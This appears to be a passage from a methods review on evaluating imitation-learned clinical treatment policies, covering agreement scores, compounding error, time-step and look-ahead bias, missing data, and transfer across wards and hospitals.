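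To narrow the interval, an analyst has to assume something about the hidden factors. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, assume that each factor acts within a single step, as a brief flare of symptoms might. Their method doesn't cover lasting factors such as chronic frailty, which are common among ICU patients.

Measures that compare probabilities, such as KL divergence, lack this protection. Suppose 100 patients are in the same recorded state, but 50 of them have a weak heart that the doctors know about and the record omits. The doctors give those 50 a little fluid and the others a lot, and everyone survives. A policy that gives each volume to a random half of the patients has a KL divergence of zero from the clinician policy. But about 50 patients get the wrong volume, and if that kills one in five, about ten die. Case-by-case agreement is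 50 per cent, so the first-disagreement bound allows up to 50 deaths and still holds.

### What the bound requires

The value of D from the original study applies only where the patients and clinical practice are the same as in the study's records. A hospital with sicker patients or different habits can't reuse it, but can calculate a new value from its own records. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) propose training a model to imitate the care of one group of sepsis patients and applying it to another, to see whether treatment varies with sex, ethnicity, insurance or the guidelines in force. If it does, a policy that matches clinicians' treatment of one group will match their treatment of the other less often.

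"The same practice" includes all the care that the policy doesn't control. A policy for fluids and vasopressors, for example, leaves antibiotics and ventilation to the staff. If staff examine patients less often because a computer sets the infusion rates, care has changed even in stays where every dose matches what a clinician would have given.

The agreement would also not occur in real use if the policy's input included a measurement taken after the doctor's decision or affected by it.

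Finally, the bound holds only if a match means the same treatment. On the AI Clinician's grid, 600 ml and three litres of fluid are both in the top level, so a policy can match the doctor's level and still give five times as much fluid. The bound also doesn't apply to inferred actions, such as those in the ECMO study by Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues, because staff may have done something quite different from what was inferred. By contrast, a policy that sets a drip to the second decimal place will almost never match a clinician, so nearly every stay has a disagreement and the bound is close to 100 points. Researchers can allow a tolerance, but then they need a medical argument that differences within it are harmless. The average error of 0.611 units of insulin an hour that Frost and Harris report might be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another whose glucose is already low.

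### From single decisions to whole stays

The table shows what different levels of agreement imply over 18 decisions, the AI Clinician's maximum per stay. In the last column, the chance of a disagreement is the same at every decision and doesn't depend on earlier ones.

| Agreement per decision | Average disagreements per stay | Largest possible difference in survival | Stays with a disagreement, if independent |
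|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 100 points | 98% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 90 points | 60% |
| 99% | 0.18 | 18 points | 17% |
| 99.9% | 0.018 | 1.8 points | 1.8% |

At 95 per cent agreement, the bound on the fall in survival is 90 points, which is useless because only 81.1 per cent of the AI Clinician's patients survived. At 99.9 per cent, the bound is informative, since mortality could rise from 18.9 to at most 20.7 per cent. Published scores are far lower. Wanjari's standard algorithm agreed with clinicians 69 per cent of the time, and at that rate the bound passes 100 points by the fourth decision.

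Even a bound of 1.8 points supports only the claim that the policy is not much worse than current care on average. There could still be 180 disputed stays in every 10,000, and the policy could have recommended something catastrophic in all of them.

Disagreements are rarely independent, because a policy that misjudges a patient at noon is likely to misjudge the same patient at four. With 95 per cent agreement, the share of stays containing a disagreement could be as low as 5 per cent if the disagreements all fell in the same few stays, or as high as 90 per cent if they were spread as thinly as possible. The per-decision score is the same in both cases, so researchers should report the share of stays with no disagreement, which they can count from the data they used for the score. They should also report how many of the stays with a disagreement ended in survival and how many in death. If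 18 of 1,000 test stays contain a disagreement, the margin of error around that 1.8 per cent runs from about 1 to 3 per cent.

Counting disagreements per stay also prevents a shorter time step from inflating the result. In the earlier example, clinicians adjusted a drip six times in 48 hours. The rule that repeats the last rate scored far higher with hourly steps than with four-hour steps, but it disagreed with clinicians six times per stay in both cases.

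### Equal scores, unequal harm

Suppose two policies each match clinicians on 98 per cent of the same 10,000 decisions. The first disagrees with them in all 200 cases where a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, because it fails to raise the vasopressor dose. The second matches the clinicians in those cases but, in 200 stable patients, chooses a dose one level above or below theirs.

The harm a policy does depends on the consequences of each mismatch with clinicians' decisions. If one policy leaves 200 patients in collapse untreated, and this raises each patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points, it causes 40 extra deaths. If another gives 200 stable patients a dose next to the one clinicians chose, and this raises each patient's risk by 0.05 percentage points, it causes 0.1 extra deaths. These risk increases are invented, but realistic ones would also differ greatly.

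The first-disagreement bound doesn't distinguish the two policies either. At 18 decisions per stay, 10,000 decisions make about 556 stays. If each disagreement falls in a different stay, the bound is 36 points for both policies. Their scores differ within the dangerous episodes, where the first policy scores 0 per cent and the second 100 per cent. Only 2 per cent of decisions fall in these episodes, so the overall score barely depends on them. Researchers therefore need to define such episodes from the patient's condition before they look at the policy's choices, and report agreement in them separately.

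### What happens after the first disagreement

When researchers score a policy on past records, every decision starts from the state that clinicians' care produced. In real use, the state also depends on the policy's own earlier choices. The 70-year-old woman with pneumonia had a blood pressure of 67 at noon, after four hours of norepinephrine. Under a policy that gave her none, it might have been 50. If doctors usually treat such patients early, the records contain few examples of what to do next, so the policy is more likely to make another mistake, a problem known as *compounding error*.

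#### How the errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a policy acts for H steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and errs at a rate of e in the states that the expert reaches. Its total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as H² × e, because the first mistake can happen at any of the H steps and can increase the loss at every step that follows. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the loss does grow this fast.

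If harm is measured in four-hour blocks of dangerously low blood pressure, 99.9 per cent agreement over 18 decisions allows up to 18² × 0.001 = 0.32 extra blocks per stay, or about 78 minutes. If every mistake affected only its own block, the limit would be about four minutes. For survival, the limit remains H × e, because a patient can die only once and the first-disagreement bound already treats any disagreement as fatal.

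Ross and colleagues also describe an example that fits drips well. Suppose a drip has two settings, and a policy works out the next setting from the last one with an error rate of 5 per cent. On the record, the last setting is always the clinician's, so the policy gets an average of 0.9 blocks wrong out of 18. In use, the last setting is the policy's own. After one error it remains on the wrong setting until a second error happens to cancel the first. The expected number of wrong blocks is then

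H/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)^(H+1)] / (4e)

which is 5.2 for H = 18 and e = 0.05. A policy that scores 95 per cent on the record would be right only 71 per cent of the time when it runs by itself. Policies that rely heavily on the previous dose are at particular risk of this.

#### When the errors stay small

The harm is smaller if mistakes are easy to correct. Ross and colleagues define u as the most extra harm a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over again immediately afterwards. The total extra harm is then at most u × H × e, if e is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches. Their training method, DAgger, is designed to lower that rate. It repeatedly runs the current policy, collects the expert's choice of action in each state the policy reaches, and adds those choices to the training data. In a hospital, this would mean letting an unfinished policy treat patients.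 Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues call such interaction ethically and practically impossible in a children's ICU.

Later work asks when a policy can avoid the quadratic growth by learning from records alone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that without further assumptions no method can avoid it, even one that questions the expert during training. Foster and colleagues identify assumptions that help. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what the expert did. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and one of the candidate policies is exactly the expert's, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

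8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the range of the reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of stays. H doesn't appear. A long stay is no worse than a short one, as long as the same rule applies at every step and the total reward has a fixed range.

This guarantee is still weak with the amount of data hospitals have. A table with 750 states and 25 actions has 25^750 possible policies, a number whose natural logarithm is about 2,414. With the AI Clinician's 13,666 training stays and a δ of 0.05, the formula gives a limit of 1.4, or 140 percentage points of survival. Lowering that limit to two points would take nearly a million stays. A cloned policy may do much better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

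Clinicians also break both assumptions. They treat similar patients differently, and for experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker result in which the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of stays. Clinicians also act on things the record omits, so perhaps no candidate policy can reproduce their choices. In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same network design as the expert, and task length made little difference in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a strong dependence on length in tasks where the learner can't observe the full situation, which are closer to learning from hospital records. It attributes this dependence to the learner's model being unable to represent the expert's behaviour, which may matter more than a shortage of data.

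#### Exact doses

The theoretical results are worse when the action is an exact dose. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. They construct two systems that a learner can't distinguish using the expert's data. Because control that stabilises one system destabilises the other, a simple, smooth policy that closely imitates the expert will fail in at least one of them. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a growth rate of 2^H for a policy that meets a standard limit on its training error.

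These are worst cases from control theory, and nobody has shown that patients behave like them. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works well if the expert's data are spread widely enough over possible states. Variation among doctors may provide some of that spread. Restricting the policy to set dose levels may also help, since errors appear to compound less with a limited set of actions, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes. But rounding a dose adds another error, which *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) tries to control. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, makes a point that also applies to hospitals, which is that low imitation error doesn't guarantee success in use. Success depends on whether the training examples cover the states the policy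 will encounter.

### Why matching cannot show benefit

A policy that copies clinicians perfectly can only match the outcomes of their care. The bound applies to benefit as well as harm, because a policy can't prevent a death in a stay where it would have changed nothing. In the earlier example of 1,000 stays, it could have saved at most the 29 patients who died in stays where it disagreed with the clinicians.

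The score also counts the clinician's choice as correct. Suppose that clinicians made the best choice in 900 of 1,000 decisions and a worse one in 100. A policy that copies them exactly scores 100 per cent, errors included. A policy that always makes the best choice scores only 90 per cent, because it disagrees with the clinicians' 100 errors. A third policy copies all 100 errors and departs from the clinicians on 100 of their best choices. It also scores 90 per cent, but it makes the best choice only 800 times. Policies with the same score can therefore be much better or much worse than the clinicians.

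*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective for imitation, which leaves out the patient's outcome. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes statins, which lower cholesterol, based only on cholesterol levels. A program that imitates these doctors would prescribe statins the same way, whether or not doing so prevented heart attacks. Weisenthal adds that departing from standard practice can also cause problems, so imitation still has some value as a restraint.

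### How a copy might improve on current care

One defence of imitation is that it makes treatment more consistent. A policy that always makes doctors' most common choice would avoid the unusual decisions a tired doctor may make at the end of a night shift. *Transcendence* (2024) shows that a model trained on many experts can outperform all of them if it picks the most likely action, which works like a majority vote. But this helps only where the majority is right. If 70 per cent of doctors choose the better of two treatments for patients in a given state, the policy always chooses it, and the error rate falls from 30 per cent to zero. If only 40 per cent choose it, the policy never does, and the error rate rises from 60 to 100 per cent. The policy's matching score depends on the size of the majority, not on whether the majority is right, so the score would be higher in the second case than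 in the first if 80 per cent of doctors there chose the worse treatment.

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, turn this idea into a method. They fit decision trees that group patients by how clinicians treated them, and build a policy from the *k* most common treatments in each group. A variant picks whichever of those *k* had the best average outcome. In the earlier example, where dose C had the best average but only two patients, the variant would choose A if *k* is 1, B if it is 2 and C if it is 3, so a small *k* excludes treatments with hardly any data. They tested the approach in rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, and estimated from records that its policies would on average do better than current practice, though they say they can't guarantee this. The estimate came from patients' outcomes, and matching clinicians'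 choices only made it more reliable. Treating similar patients the same way can also do harm if doctors had good reasons for treating them differently and the record omits those reasons.

Another reply is that even a policy that only copies doctors might give the right treatment sooner, because a computer can reassess a patient every few minutes while a doctor may be busy elsewhere. This could benefit patients, but an action-matching score either counts the earlier treatment as a mismatch or, with long time steps, misses it. Earlier treatment is also a different course of care, so the bound no longer guarantees the doctors' results.

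Researchers could also try to copy only the best care, for example by training on patients who survived. That mostly selects patients who were less ill. Suppose 100 mild and 100 severe cases share the same recorded state. Doctors give a low dose to the mild cases, of whom 95 survive, and a high dose to the severe ones, of whom 60 survive. High doses make up half of all treatments but only 39 per cent of those given to survivors (60 of 155). A policy trained on survivors would therefore favour the low dose, although these figures are no evidence that it is better.

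A more sophisticated approach estimates how good each clinician is. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) describes a method that learns a policy and each demonstrator's skill together, using information about who gave which demonstration. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also estimates how good each action was, and reports better results than earlier methods on simulated control tasks, including with poor demonstrators. Skill is harder to estimate from hospital records. Often a doctor sets a target and a nurse adjusts the drip, so the dose reflects both their decisions. If senior doctors take the sickest patients, their decisions may look unusual and their patients may do worse, even though their judgement is better. Without outcomes, such a method has to infer skill from patterns in the actions, so it can rate a common mistake as skilled.

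Ejilemele (2025), in *Modeling Diverse Treatment Policies from Observational Health Data*, applied a multi-expert method to MIMIC records. The method separates treatment strategies without requiring the number of clinicians in advance, and it predicted the next action better than the methods Ejilemele compared it with. The MIMIC data included no known expert policies to check the strategies against, so Ejilemele relied on plots, which showed variations that made clinical sense. Identifying which strategy is best for patients would require evidence about their outcomes.

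## Checking the record: timing, missing information and the move from ICU to ward

An action-matching score is meaningful only if each row of data records what the doctor knew before a decision and what the doctor then did. Researchers build these rows from hospital databases, which store events with times attached. Mistakes in building the rows can raise or lower the score even if the policy is no better or worse.

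### From events to rows

Most researchers cut each stay into equal blocks of time, as in the AI Clinician study, and reduce the measurements and treatments in each block to single values. They fill gaps with the most recent earlier value or a typical one. They then pair the measurements, as the state, with the treatments, as the action.

The pairing can get the order of events wrong. Suppose a patient has been on an insulin drip at 2 units an hour since the previous evening, and the researchers use four-hour blocks starting at 04:00, 08:00 and noon. The target range for glucose is 3.9 to 10 mmol/L.

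| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Glucose 7.0 mmol/L |
| 08:30 | Glucose 8.0 mmol/L |
| 10:20 | Glucose 14.0 mmol/L |
| 10:34 | Nurse raises insulin from 2 to 5 units an hour |
| 11:45 | Glucose 11.0 mmol/L |

The nurse raised the insulin because glucose had reached 14.0. In the block from 08:00 to noon, the drip ran at 2 units an hour for 154 minutes and at 5 for 86 minutes, an average of 3.1. Researchers could turn this into a row in three ways:

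| Source of the state | State | Action | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same block as the action | Mean glucose 11.0 | 3.1 units an hour | Includes a reading taken 71 minutes after the change |
| Preceding block | Glucose 7.0 | 3.1 units an hour | Insulin seems to rise at a normal glucose, which then climbs to 11.0 |
| All events before the decision | Glucose 14.0, up from 8.0, on 2 units an hour | Raise to 5 units an hour | None |

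Agreement can be inflated when a policy receives readings from the same time block as the treatment decision. Suppose 1,000 blocks begin with the same high glucose, and clinicians raise the insulin in 500 of them for reasons that aren't in the record. A policy that receives only the first reading can match half of the decisions. By the end of the block, glucose has fallen in 80 per cent of the cases where clinicians raised the insulin and in 30 per cent of the others. A policy that also receives this later reading can choose "raise" whenever glucose fell, which matches 400 + 350 = 750 decisions. Its score rises from 50 to 75 per cent because it infers the treatment from its effect, using a reading that isn't available when a clinician has to choose the dose.

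### How often blocks reverse cause and effect

Taking the state from the preceding block prevents this leak, known as *look-ahead bias*, but it often makes the cause of a decision appear to come after it. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens in 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on insulin drips. They looked for high glucose readings followed within four hours by an increase in insulin, and low readings followed by a decrease or a stop. If the reading and the response fall in the same block, the row pairs the response with older readings, and the reading that prompted the response appears to be a result of it.

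This reversal affected more than 70 per cent of the pairs, even with one-hour blocks. Wider blocks made it more common because they are more likely to contain both the reading and the response. If the response comes L minutes after the reading, the chance that both fall in the same W-minute block is 1 − L/W, provided that L is shorter than W and the block boundaries fall at random. Frost and colleagues found 39,342 responses to high glucose, with a median delay of 14 minutes, which gives a 77 per cent chance of sharing a one-hour block and a 94 per cent chance of sharing a four-hour block. For the 2,049 responses to low glucose, the median delay was 8 minutes, which gives 87 and 97 per cent. The faster staff respond, the more likely the blocks are to reverse the order, so the problem is worst for urgent decisions.

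Averaging also hides dangerous readings. A glucose of 3.0 followed by one of 8.0 has a mean of 5.5, so the patient's glucose looks normal in that row. Frost and colleagues found that blocks hid a significant number of both high and low episodes and merged separate insulin adjustments into one.

None of this has to lower an action-matching score. If researchers build the training and test rows in the same way, both contain the same distortions, and a policy can learn to reproduce them. It then agrees with a policy that no clinician followed. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 used data converted to regular time steps. Only one explicitly modelled the irregular timing of decisions.

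### What happened when the policies ran on simulated patients

To see how much the distortion matters, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies of insulin control. A program trained by trial and error stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician. Each insulin rate it chose stayed in force for a random period between ten minutes and two hours. The researchers used its records to train one policy by behaviour cloning and two by offline reinforcement learning, repeating the training on four versions of the data: with the original timings, with a decision every ten minutes, in two-hour blocks and in four-hour blocks. They then tested the policies on six virtual patients excluded from training.

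With the original timings, both reinforcement learning policies clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. When the data were grouped into four-hour blocks, all three policies did worse than the simulated clinician, and as much as 60 per cent worse than policies trained on the original timings. This included the behaviour-cloned policy, which was trained only to copy the simulated clinician. Estimates made from the blocked data did not reveal the poor performance, because they predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

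The ten-minute version contained no averages, but it still led to worse policies than the original timings. A rate that ran for two hours appears in it as twelve separate decisions. A policy trained on it may recommend a high dose as if it could be corrected ten minutes later, when in practice the dose will run for much longer.

These effects may be larger or smaller in real hospitals. The simulated clinician made decisions at random times, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The policies also had very few inputs, mainly glucose, insulin, meals and the time of day, so averaging may have removed a larger share of the useful information than it would in an ICU record. The reversed pairs, by contrast, come from real patients.

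### Choosing the time step

If shorter time blocks put fewer events in the wrong order, researchers could shorten them. Sun and Tang tested whether this helps by comparing blocks of one to eight hours in sepsis. They paired each state with the action from the next block, which rules out look-ahead bias but means each action is matched with older information. With four-hour blocks, a dose that a doctor changes at 15:50 is paired with readings taken between 08:00 and noon.

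They also tested each policy on data divided into the other step lengths, for example by repeating a four-hour policy's dose level in four one-hour steps. They concluded that policies trained with one- and two-hour steps performed best and were the most stable, provided that training used a fixed estimate of the clinician policy. But the differences were small. On a scale where 100 means every patient survives, clinicians scored 94.1. The estimate was 95.8 for the one-hour policy on hourly data (margin of error 93.5 to 97.9) and 94.1 for the eight-hour policy on eight-hour data (92.0 to 95.7).

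Shorter steps also leave less evidence for such estimates. More decisions per stay mean more points where the policy can differ from what clinicians did, so fewer stays resemble the care it would have recommended. The test set had about 2,760 stays. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted stays that would carry as much information, was 306 for the eight-hour policy and 48 for the one-hour policy. Part of that gap comes from the minimum sample sizes that Sun and Tang set by hand for each step length when they selected the policies.

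Longer time steps lose information about danger as well as decisions. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) trained models to predict low blood glucose in MIMIC-III patients. Lengthening the steps from one hour to two reduced AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.88, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when the event is rare, fell from 0.38 to 0.29.

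### What the record leaves out

Correcting the timing of a record doesn't recover information that nobody wrote down. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* gives clinicians' overall impression of a patient as an example of a missing factor that may bias a policy's recommendations. Patients with identical recorded measurements can differ greatly in the signs that may shape this impression, such as cold, mottled skin, new confusion or difficulty breathing.

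Records can also omit the reasons for a treatment. If a patient refused aggressive care, or the staff moved to comfort care, a policy can copy the withdrawal of treatment as though it were a way to treat shock. During a shortage of norepinephrine, doctors may use a vasopressor they would not normally choose. If the record holds only the dose, a policy trained on those months learns the substitution as though doctors preferred it.

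On wards, researchers may have records of drug orders but no proof that staff gave the drugs. Suppose doctors order 100 doses of insulin, and nurses withhold ten because the patients aren't eating. A policy that recommends all 100 doses matches the orders perfectly, but the ten withheld doses could have caused dangerously low glucose. The data the policy learned from don't include the nurses' decisions to withhold them.

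Data from more patients wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose again that 100 patients are in the same recorded state, and half have a weak heart that only the doctors know about. This time, doctors give a large volume of fluid to ten of the patients with weak hearts and 40 of the others, and 40 of these 50 patients survive. A new policy would give the large volume to everyone. If the ten who died were the ten with weak hearts, 50 of the 100 patients would survive under the policy. If all ten deaths were among the others, 87 or 88 would survive. The record is the same in both cases, and would still be the same with a million patients in the same proportions.

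*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) gives the general condition. The data can determine a new policy's average outcome only if, for each action, the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing it to the clinicians' probability is the same for all patient histories that share a record. In the example, the ratio for the large volume is 1/0.2 = 5 for weak hearts and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the others, so the condition fails. The same failure occurs when researchers merge different histories by averaging them into a block or rounding them into a group. They can separate those histories again by going back to the original events, but they can't recover an examination that nobody recorded.

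### When the timing of a test reveals the decision

Doctors order tests because they suspect something, so the presence of a result in the record is informative whatever its value. Suppose a ward record holds 1,000 four-hour blocks. Doctors ordered a lactate test in 100 of them and then gave fluids in 60 of those. They also gave fluids in 45 of the other 900. A rule that recommends fluids whenever there is a new lactate result, whatever its value, matches 60 + 855 = 915 decisions, including 60 of the 105 decisions to give fluids (57 per cent). A rule that never recommends fluids matches 895 decisions, but none of the decisions to give fluids.

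The rule works only because a doctor has already recognised that the patient may be in trouble, so it can't give a warning before the doctor suspects a problem. If the hospital started measuring lactate in every patient in every block, the rule would recommend fluids in all 1,000 blocks, and its agreement with clinicians would fall to 10.5 per cent.

Researchers can give a policy this information without intending to. When they fill gaps by carrying the last value forward, an old result repeats exactly from one row to the next and a new one usually differs, so the data show when staff repeated the test. Building rows from individual events doesn't remove the problem. Frost and Harris, for example, included a decision at every glucose measurement in their insulin dataset, and how often staff measured glucose partly reflects how worried they were. A policy that runs automatically every hour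 would make many decisions at times when no clinician had thought a measurement necessary.

A useful check is to train a second policy using only the times of the tests, without their results. If it matches clinicians nearly as often as the full policy, most of the agreement comes from clinicians' own suspicions or routines, and the full policy may have learned little about how to respond to the results.

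### Rebuilding the rows to test the score

The most direct check is to rebuild every row in strict time order, so that it includes only information that was available to staff before the decision. A blood test result should carry the time the laboratory reported it, which may be an hour after a nurse took the sample. The action should be what staff did next, at the time they did it.

If the original rows took the state and action from the same block, agreement may fall when researchers move the state to the preceding block. The fall could come from removing look-ahead bias or from losing recent readings the doctor had. In the insulin example, the move discards both the reading of 11.0 taken after the change and the reading of 14.0 that prompted it. Rebuilding the rows from individual events separates the two explanations, because it keeps the 14.0 and discards the 11.0. If agreement recovers,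 the policy was missing recent information, but if it stays low, the original score probably depended on readings from after the decision.

Treatment times within the original blocks can also provide a quick warning sign. A treatment given at 08:10 has almost four hours to affect the measurements in a block that ends at noon, while one given at 11:50 has ten minutes. If a policy detects early treatments much more often than late ones, it may be relying on measurements that the treatments have already changed.

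Researchers should then recalculate the score with several step lengths and, at each length, compare it with the score for repeating the last dose. If a policy beats this baseline only with four-hour steps, its advantage may come from the step length.

Removing past treatments from the inputs shows how much of the agreement comes from continuity. Luo did this with hourly insulin doses in 8,472 ICU stays from MIMIC-III, using five types of neural network to imitate clinicians' choices among five dose levels:

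| Inputs | AUROC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the previous dose | 0.86–0.91 | 0.38–0.48 |
| With the previous dose | 0.98 | 0.80–0.81 |

Adding the previous dose as an input nearly doubled macro-F1 and almost eliminated the differences between the networks. Clinicians know the previous dose when they choose the next one, so including it isn't look-ahead bias. Luo suggests that it also reflects their intentions and caution. But much of the 0.98 score may come from doses that stayed at the same level, so the score alone doesn't show that the network has learned how clinicians respond to a patient's glucose.

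Other inputs can still reveal the previous dose after it has been deleted. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reduced patients' records to 60 states and found that these separated patients who had received a diuretic the day before from those who hadn't, although the states had not been trained to do so. Diuretics make patients pass more urine, so a urine total can reveal the drug even after researchers remove the medication list. Researchers therefore have to retrain the policy without these inputs, because blanking out an input in a finished policy tests only how the policy performs when a value is missing.

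### From intensive care to the ward

An ICU nurse usually looks after one or two patients, while a ward nurse looks after several and may measure blood pressure only a few times a day. A policy trained in the ICU and moved to a ward therefore receives fewer and older readings, and usually lacks many inputs, such as arterial blood gases.

How the software fills these gaps can change its advice. Luo carried earlier values forward and filled the remaining gaps with the median from the training patients. If a hospital applied the same rule to an ICU-trained policy on a ward, a patient with no lactate result would be assigned the median lactate level of the ICU training patients. The policy might then recommend treatment for someone whose doctors had seen no reason to order the test.

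Treatment also changes less often on wards, so high agreement is easier to achieve there. Suppose a policy detects 60 per cent of the changes clinicians make and proposes a needless change in 3 per cent of the other decisions. Suppose also that clinicians change treatment in 100 of 1,000 decisions in the ICU but only 20 of 1,000 on the ward.

| Per 1,000 decisions | ICU | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Matches by the policy | 933 | 963 |
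| Matches by a rule that never changes treatment | 900 | 980 |
| Changes the policy proposes | 87 | 41 |
| Proposed changes that clinicians did not make | 27 (31%) | 29 (71%) |

The policy scores three points higher on the ward than in the ICU, although it is no better at detecting when a patient needs a change in treatment. It beat the static rule in the ICU but does worse than that rule on the ward. Most of its proposals on the ward would also be false alarms, and staff might start to ignore them.

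Ward records also reflect the working day. Doctors make many decisions on their morning rounds, so a policy that receives the time of day can score well by matching the staff timetable, predicting changes in the morning and none at night. Staffing also determines how long a bad recommendation lasts. Suppose a policy trained in the ICU recommends fluid at 500 ml an hour, a rate meant to be reviewed after one hour. If the next check on the ward is four hours later, the patient will have received two litres by then.

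Lee and colleagues' diuretic study matches a policy to this slower pace. It covers 36,570 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, both in and outside the ICU, of adults who came through the emergency department and needed extra oxygen. The researchers divided each stay into 24-hour blocks starting at 06:00, shortly before most rounds, and assumed that clinicians based each day's decision on the previous day's data. The only choice was whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid.

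The resulting policy is close to current practice by design. In 36 of its 60 states it leaves the decision to clinicians, in 22 it recommends what most of them do, and in two it recommends something else. Each state covers about 1.7 per cent of patient-days, so the policy differs from the majority choice on roughly 3 per cent of them. Its closeness to current practice makes it easier to introduce and check. However, an overall agreement score would mostly count deferrals and common choices, and would reveal almost nothing about the two states where following the policy could alter care.

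An ICU-trained policy may also lack the inputs it needs in the emergency department, where staff have had little time to collect them. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) chose the AI Clinician as a test case for whether emergency records are adequate for such a model. They point out that pivotal moments in sepsis care occur in the emergency department, before a patient reaches the ICU.

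### Other hospitals and later years

A policy can lose much of its advantage over clinicians at another hospital, even on the same kind of ward. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* compared the doses of a policy called GLUCOSE and of the treating clinicians with the average dose recommended by two senior endocrinologists. In ten patients from the original data, the mean error was 0.9 units of insulin an hour for the policy and 1.97 for the clinicians. In ten patients from an external dataset, the errors were 1.90 and 2.24. The policy's error roughly doubled and its advantage shrank from about 1.1 units an hour to 0.3, although the exact size of the drop is uncertain with so few patients.

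The endocrinologists whose recommendations served as the reference saw each patient's complete record, including the doses given and the glucose levels that followed, while the policy received only the current state. Their recommendations may be good, but they relied on information that no clinician had at the time of treatment. Some of the treating clinicians' error against this reference may therefore come from not knowing what happened later.

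Scores don't always fall this much. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports that an insulin policy's doses differed from clinicians' by a mean of 1.10 units on internal test data and 1.20 on external data, with more than 30,000 doses in each set. The increase is only 9 per cent, though that is more than chance would explain. Whether the policy transferred well depends on how predictable the doses were in each place. If repeating the previous dose gave an error of 1.5 units internally and 1.2 externally, the policy would have lost its entire advantage over that simple rule.

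A policy's agreement score can also change because the second hospital has different patients. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022), a study of a risk score rather than a treatment policy, septic shock affected 31.3 per cent of patients at a university hospital in Utrecht and 23.3 per cent of those in MIMIC-III. If a policy matched clinicians 95 per cent of the time in patients without shock and 70 per cent in patients with it, its overall score would be 89.2 per cent with the MIMIC-III mix and 87.2 per cent with the Utrecht mix. Reporting agreement separately for patients with and without shock would show that only the mix of patients had changed.

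To test transfer, researchers should keep whole hospitals out of training and report the score for each one separately, because an average can hide a hospital where the policy fails. They should also train on earlier years and test on later ones. A random split mixes old and new practice in both sets, so it can't show whether the policy still fits after guidelines, drug supplies or charting systems change.

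Lee and colleagues trained their policy on admissions from 2015 to 2018, when mortality was 5.2 per cent, and tested it on those from 2019, when mortality was 6.2 per cent. As a first check, they used their model of clinicians' choices in the earlier years to estimate mortality in 2019, and the estimate matched the true figure. A large gap would have suggested that practice had changed or that the 60 states failed to capture it. The match is reassuring, but changes in different groups of patients could cancel out in an average. The test year also ended before COVID-19 changed which patients needed oxygen in hospital, so a hospital that wants to use the policy now would have to repeat the check on its own recent records.

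## Testing the policy on altered patients and known hazards

The checks so far use patients' data as recorded. Researchers can also change a patient's data, run the policy again and compare the two recommendations. Some dangerous rules show up only this way, because the situations that expose them are too rare to affect an action-matching score.

### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose a policy recommends norepinephrine at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute for the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia, whose mean arterial pressure was 58 mmHg at 08:00. A researcher lowers the pressure in her data to 48 mmHg, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the policy again. The recommended dose should rise or stay the same. If it drops to 0.05, the policy has a fault, and the researcher can tell this without knowing whether the patient survived.

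The test measures how the policy responds to data. The policy is a program, so researchers can run it on any input and see exactly what it recommends. The test doesn't estimate what would have happened to the woman if her pressure had been 48, or if she had received twice the dose. Researchers can answer those questions only by comparing her with other patients, which brings back the problem of unmeasured confounding. People call both kinds of question "counterfactual", so a reader may mistake a passed response test for evidence about outcomes.

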